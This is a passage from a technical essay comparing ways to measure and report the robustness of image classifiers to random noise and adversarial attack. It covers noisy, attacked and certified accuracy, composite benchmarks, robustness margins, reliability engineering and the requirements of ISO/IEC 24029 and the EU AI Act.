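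The small-box network had one of the lowest bounds, even after Mu and Lim combined proofs with sampling. This is plausible because certified training at 8/255 greatly reduces clean accuracy.

### Does the common scale measure robustness to attack?

Tower robustness is only an upper bound on robust accuracy. A network with a Tower robustness of 30% has a robust accuracy of at most 30%, but one with a Tower robustness of 99% could have any robust accuracy from 0% to 99%. The linear classifier in the earlier calculation had a Tower robustness very close to 100%, even though every image had an adversarial example.

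Mu and Lim blur this distinction when they describe their result as "a computable lower bound to guarantee adversarial robustness", but the bound guarantees a level of accuracy under random perturbations. In their carnival game, this corresponds to the average payout to players assigned to machines at random. An attacker is a player who can look inside the machine and make it pay out whenever it contains any money.

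CVaR training comes first in their CIFAR-10 ranking, but Robey and colleagues' CVaR-trained network had 0.71% accuracy under attack, compared with 47.07% for their PGD-trained one. Small-box training, the only one of the six methods designed to produce proofs, comes near the bottom. This ordering may be reasonable for random noise, but someone who expects attacks would do better with almost any of the adversarially trained networks.

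The common scale therefore resolves the disagreement between metrics by choosing the probabilistic one. Certified accuracy gives only a loose lower bound on Tower robustness, and a certified network scores no higher because its guarantee covers the worst perturbation as well as the typical one. Two networks can both have a Tower robustness of 60% even if one has proofs for 60% of inputs and the other has an adversarial example near every input.

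Wang, Zhang and colleagues use a more general definition that keeps this information. They take any score for a single input and average it over the data:

global robustness = average over (x, y) of s(x, y)

If s is 1 when the whole ball is free of errors and 0 otherwise, the result is robust accuracy. If s is 1 − p(x), the result is Tower robustness. If s is the lowest accuracy under any allowed noise distribution, the result lies between the two. All three are probabilities of a correct answer for a random input, so they share a scale from 0 to 1. They always fall in the same order, but each assumes a different source of perturbations.

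## What makes a robustness score interpretable and a comparison fair

A robustness score is easy to interpret if it is the probability of an event one can describe, such as a correct answer to a randomly perturbed photograph. A comparison is fair if the scores of all the networks describe the same event. These two ideas lead to five tests:

1. One can describe in a sentence the event whose probability the score gives.
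2. Every network's score has the same denominator, ideally all the test images.
3. The tester declares every free parameter and uses the same values for every network.
4. The score comes with its uncertainty.
5. The score doesn't depend on which other networks are in the comparison, or on an attack designed for one of them.

The third and fourth tests depend on the tester as well as the metric, so the table lists what a tester must declare and what the uncertainty must cover.

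| Metric | Describable event? | Same denominator? | Parameters besides norm and radius | Uncertainty besides the choice of images | Free of pool and attack? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy accuracy (Tower robustness) | Yes | Yes | Noise distribution | Random draws | Yes |
| Conditional noisy accuracy | Yes | No | Noise distribution | Random draws | Yes |
| Threshold robustness | Yes | Yes, if all images count | Noise distribution, tolerance, confidence level | Images near the tolerance | Yes |
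| Attacked accuracy | Yes | Yes | Attack | Adversarial examples the attack missed | No |
| Attack success rate | Yes | No | Attack | Adversarial examples the attack missed | No |
| Certified accuracy | Yes | Yes | Verifier, time limit | Robust images without a proof | Yes, but not of the verifier |
| Defense Optimality Index | No | Yes | Attacks, pool of networks | Distances the attacks overestimated | No |
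| PRBench composite | No | No | Weights, metrics, pool, attack | That of every component | No |

Noisy accuracy does best on these tests, but the tests don't show whether a score measures the event that matters to the user. For example, PRBench's standard CIFAR-10 network has high noisy accuracy, although AutoAttack fools the network on every image.

The fifth test conflicts with good security practice. If a defence masks its gradients, finding the errors may require an attack designed for that defence. But an attack designed for one network tightens the upper bound on that network's robust accuracy and leaves the other networks' bounds loose. It is fairer to run every attack on every network and count an image as an error if any attack succeeds. Mu and Lim mention another option, a fixed set of adversarial images for all networks. It is quick and consistent, but they warn of overfitting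 to the set. It is also an easier test than attacks computed from each network's own gradients.

### When is a one-point lead real?

Suppose an attack leaves network C correct on 710 of 1,000 images and network D on 700. If each network were tested on its own random sample of images, the standard error of the one-point difference would be 2.0 points, so the lead would be too small to distinguish the networks. If both were tested on the same images, the standard error would depend on how many images only one network gets right. If C alone is right on 30 images and D alone on 20, the standard error is 0.7 points and the lead is still uncertain. If C alone is right on 10 images and D alone on none, the standard error is 0.3 points and the lead is probably real.

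Readers can't work this out from two percentages. They need the result for each image, or at least the two counts of disagreements. Even then, the calculation compares two trained networks, not the training methods, which may give different results in another run.

### The case for one number and a composite that fails it

Mu and Lim want a single measure that estimates a definite probability, as test accuracy does. A single number also lets researchers rank networks.

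Zhang and colleagues also offer a single number in PRBench, but they compute it as a weighted sum of rescaled metrics. They rescale each metric so that the worst network scores 0 and the best scores 1, reversing the metrics on which lower is better. The sum covers clean accuracy, accuracy under attack, accuracy under noise, the generalisation gap and training time. Adversarial training methods rank highest when the weights are equal and all datasets and architectures are combined.

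With this kind of rescaling, how two networks rank against each other can depend on a third network. The next table applies the rescaling to PRBench's CIFAR-10 ResNet-18s, using one equally weighted metric for each of the five aspects. The metrics are clean accuracy, accuracy under AutoAttack, conditional noisy accuracy, the drop in conditional noisy accuracy from training to test images, and seconds per pass.

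| Training | Composite without AT-PR | Composite with AT-PR |
|---|---|---|
| Corruption | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| Standard | 0.54 | 0.54 |
| PGD | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| CVaR | 0.41 | 0.54 |
| AT-PR | – | 0.44 |

Standard training ranks above PGD training among the first four networks, but adding the fifth, AT-PR, reverses their order even though neither network has changed. AT-PR takes 160 seconds per pass, which extends the time scale and raises PGD training's speed score from 0.53 to 0.83.

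Rescaling also determines how much a point on one metric counts relative to a point on another. Among the five networks, the two-point range in conditional noisy accuracy counts as much as the 46-point range in accuracy under AutoAttack. Equal weights make training time, which users of the finished network never notice, as important as resistance to attack. They also penalise the generalisation gap, which the test scores already include. Equal weighting is therefore not neutral, though it could be defended for a particular purpose.

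### Mass, shape and access

Huang (2026), in *A Measure-Geometric Theory of Robustness in Machine Learning*, argues that a scalar score records only one projection of a richer structure. The theory starts from the smallest perturbation that makes the network lose its correct answer on an input, and separates three things:

- Vulnerable mass is the share of the data for which that perturbation is within a given radius. Over correctly classified inputs, it is the share that have an adversarial example.
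- Shape is the way vulnerable inputs lie among safe ones. If the two are finely interlaced, a verifier has to split the problem into many small pieces before it can separate them.
- Access is an attack's ability to reach the errors with the information it has, such as the gradient of a loss.

When the radius grows by a small amount t, Huang's law for the newly vulnerable mass is

new mass ∝ t^γ, with γ = (m − d)/β

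Here m is the dimension of the surface the data lie on, and d is the number of directions along that surface in which the size of the smallest perturbation stays constant to first order. The exponent β describes how that size grows in the other directions (1 for linear growth, 2 for quadratic). In the ordinary case d is m − 1 and β is 1, so γ is 1 and doubling the extra radius doubles the new mass. If d is m − 2 instead, doubling the extra radius quadruples the new mass.

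Huang states the law for almost every radius, which is too general for some cases in the theory. At a radius where d = m − 1 and β = 2, γ is one half and the curve of vulnerable mass would be infinitely steep. This can happen only at exceptional radii, because a curve that never falls and never exceeds 100% has a finite slope almost everywhere.

An attack's access to an error depends mainly on the angle between its path and the direction that most quickly reduces the remaining distance to that error. At an angle of 60°, each unit of movement brings the attack only half a unit closer. Under the simplest version of Huang's bound, the final perturbation may then be up to twice as large as necessary. An attack limited to 1.5 times the smallest harmful perturbation may therefore fail on a vulnerable input. If it does, attacked accuracy overstates robustness, as it does with gradient masking.

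Real networks show the same difference between how much vulnerable mass there is and how easily an attack can find it. Running an attack for longer made it succeed on most of the images where the ViT-B/16 encoder had seemed robust, although the network and its vulnerable mass stayed the same.

The theory gives a good reason to report more than one number, but it doesn't replace the existing metrics. Huang describes the theory's scope as structural rather than algorithmic and offers no experiments. Vulnerable mass also counts an input with one rare error as fully vulnerable, so a tester would still need the failure share p(x).

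### Publishing the whole distribution

Bosman and colleagues offer a more practical alternative to a single score. They object that to measure robust accuracy, the tester must choose a radius in advance, perhaps without knowing enough to justify it, and that the result doesn't show how large a perturbation each input can withstand. Two networks may both have 60% robust accuracy at a radius of 8/255, even if most of the robust inputs fail at 9/255 in one network but not until 20/255 in the other.

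They therefore estimate the largest provably safe radius for each input and publish the distribution of these radii. Their search runs several verification queries at different radii in parallel. If one query proves the input safe at 4/255, the input is also safe at every smaller radius, so the search can cancel the queries at those radii.

In 11 of 12 conventional networks for handwritten digits, the radii were consistent with a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of the radius follows a bell curve. The distributions for training and test images didn't differ significantly. An image that was hard to perturb for one network was usually hard to perturb for the others, though this correlation was weaker on test images.

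Such regularities would let us describe a whole distribution with two numbers, but they may not extend to the networks people most want to compare. Most of the adversarially trained networks didn't follow a log-normal distribution. For CIFAR-10 and traffic signs, complete verification required too much computation to give reliable distributions.

Kielhöfer and colleagues reduce the distribution to one number, the robustness margin. The tester chooses an acceptable failure rate σ, often 5%, and the margin is the largest radius at which at most a share σ of correctly classified inputs fail. They argue that engineers already know how to set an acceptable failure rate, but few know how to choose a radius.

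The choice of σ can still reverse a ranking. In the earlier example, network P's five images had minimum distances of 5, 5, 6, 6 and 7, and network Q's had 1, 2, 9, 10 and 12, in units of 1/255. If one image in five may fail, P has the larger margin, 5/255 to 2/255. If two in five may fail, Q has the larger margin, 9/255 to 6/255. The margin also leaves out misclassified images, so it should be reported with clean accuracy.

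The margin comes with a confidence interval, which can show when a comparison needs more data. In the reported experiments, reliably picking the more robust network took about 200 images with no assumption about the distribution, and about 100 when it was assumed to be log-normal. A rougher guarantee needs only 59 random images. The smallest safe radius among them is, with 95% confidence, no larger than the true margin at σ = 5%, because the chance that all 59 exceed that margin is 0.95⁵⁹, or 4.8%.

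### When is adversarial training worth its cost?

A weighted sum is easier to defend if the weights are probabilities. Suppose an attacker perturbs a share q of a network's inputs and the rest receive random noise. Then

expected accuracy = q × attacked accuracy + (1 − q) × noisy accuracy

PRBench's standard network scores 0% under AutoAttack and about 92.6% under noise at 8/255, and its PGD-trained network scores 46.3% and 83.5%. The PGD-trained network is better when

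46.3q + 83.5(1 − q) > 92.6(1 − q)

which gives q > 9.1/55.4, or about 16%.

This calculation assumes that attackers choose their targets at random, succeed exactly as often as AutoAttack, and stay within 8/255. It also assumes that noise never corrects a misclassified image and that all errors are equally harmful. The break-even point changes substantially if some of these assumptions change.

| Change | PGD training is better above |
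|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| The other inputs have no noise | 19% |
| The other inputs have uniform noise up to 0.08 | 0% |
| A stronger attack leaves the PGD-trained network at 40% | 19% |
| Weaker attackers leave the two networks at 30% and 60% | 23% |
| An error under attack costs 10 times as much | 1.9% |
| An error under attack costs 100 times as much | 0.2% |

The last two rows multiply the harm from errors under attack by a factor C, which changes the condition to q/(1 − q) > 0.196/C. An attacker who wants a car to miss a stop sign picks the error that does the most damage, so C may be large. The share q may also depend on the choice of network, since attackers have more reason to try if they know they will succeed.

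Comparing only two networks can miss better options. In PRBench's main CIFAR-10 comparison of ten ResNet-18s, neither of these two has the highest expected accuracy at any q. Corruption training is highest up to a q of about 12%, the KL-PGD variant from about 12% to about 50%, and the adversarial training method TRADES from about 50% to about 97%. Above that, clean logit pairing leads TRADES, but by a margin far too small to trust.

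### From accuracy to reliability

Reliability engineers have long used weighted averages of this kind. An operational profile lists the situations a system will meet in use and how often each will occur. Suppose a neural network errs on 1% of daytime camera images and 20% of night images. If 10% of the images it processes in use are taken at night, its error rate is 2.9%, but on a test set with equal numbers of each it would be 10.5%. Both the original images and the perturbations need realistic frequencies, which uniform noise on a benchmark doesn't provide.

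For a system that responds to separate requests, such as the emergency shutdown of a nuclear plant, Zhao names the probability of failure per demand as the relevant measure. If every input is a demand and every wrong label is a failure, this probability is one minus expected accuracy. With 1% of inputs under attack, it is 8.3% for the standard network and 16.9% for the PGD-trained one. For systems that run continuously, such as flight control software, engineers use failures per unit of time. Converting between the two measures requires care, because a camera that misreads one frame will often misread the next for the same reason.

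Zhao stresses that safety is a property of the whole system. If a second sensor caught 99% of the standard network's errors, whatever their cause, the probability of an undetected failure would fall from 8.3% to 0.083%. The benefit would be much smaller if fog or darkness made both the network and the sensor fail at once, so an estimate for the network alone isn't enough to determine how safe the system is.

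The acceptable level must also come from outside the network. Zhao points to safety standards that set limits according to how critical the system is, and to principles such as reducing risk as far as reasonably practicable. Showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand takes 2,995 failure-free demands drawn at random from the operational profile. Random testing can't provide such evidence for the attacked share, since a future attacker's choices aren't a random sample of past ones.

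Zhao associates adversarial robustness with security and probabilistic robustness with safety. This distinction helps in choosing tests, but an attack can also cause an accident, so a safety estimate needs both terms of the formula. Zhao considers it an open problem to combine estimates for single inputs, along with their uncertainties, into a claim about a complete system.

### What standards and law require

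ISO/IEC 24029 is a series from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) on the robustness of neural networks. The first part, ISO (2021), gives an overview of existing methods. The second, ISO (2023), covers formal methods, which prove that a network has a given property. The third, ISO (2025), is a draft on statistical methods, and ISO recorded the close of voting on it on 28 April 2026.

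The draft supports several of the five tests. Developers must document the intended domain of use and the perturbations they expect there. They must set thresholds before the assessment and justify them. Where possible, they must test each perturbation separately and then in meaningful combinations. They should also check that the network still meets its thresholds after being moved to hardware with different numerical precision.

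One of the draft's methods follows reliability engineering. The tester sets a critical probability in advance, estimates the probability of a violation, and calls the network robust if the estimate is below the critical probability. The rule doesn't specify a confidence level, so a tester who saw no violations in 100 draws could estimate the probability as zero and pass the network at any critical probability, although the true probability of a violation might be nearly 3%.

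Other methods in the draft can mislead for reasons that have come up before:

- A network can pass by having a small drop in performance under perturbation. In Robey and colleagues' CIFAR-10 tests, noise cost the standard network 3.1 points of accuracy and the PGD-trained one 0.2. With a limit of one point, only the PGD-trained network would pass, although it is right seven points less often under noise.
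- The draft treats low entropy, which means confident output probabilities, as a sign of robustness. Rescaling a network's scores can lower the entropy without changing a single label.
- For adversarial robustness, it suggests the error rate at a fixed maximum perturbation and lists the fast gradient sign method among suitable attacks, although stronger attacks can find many adversarial examples that it misses.

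Article 15 of the EU's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, is less specific and sets no norm, radius or minimum score. It requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives, and the instructions for use must state their accuracy and the metrics behind it. One paragraph covers errors and faults, and another covers attacks, including adversarial examples. A developer who reported only noisy accuracy would therefore have evidence relevant to errors and faults but almost none about attacks.

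### A minimal reporting set

Most of the disagreements between metrics become visible if a report on a classifier includes the following:

- Clean accuracy, the number of test images and how the tester chose them.
- The norm and at least three radii, including one below and one above the training radius.
- Noisy accuracy over all images, with the noise distribution, the number of draws per image and the standard error. A conditional score can appear beside it.
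- Attacked accuracy over all images, with the names, versions and settings of the attacks, which should be the same for every network.
- Certified accuracy where a verifier can run, with the time limit and the share of images it left undecided.
- Any tolerance, confidence level or weights, with the reasons for them and a statement that the tester fixed them before seeing the results.
- A file with each image's clean result, number of errors under noise, result under attack and smallest known adversarial distance. With these, readers can change the denominator, try another tolerance or test whether a lead is real.
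- Results from several training runs, if the report compares training methods and not just finished networks.
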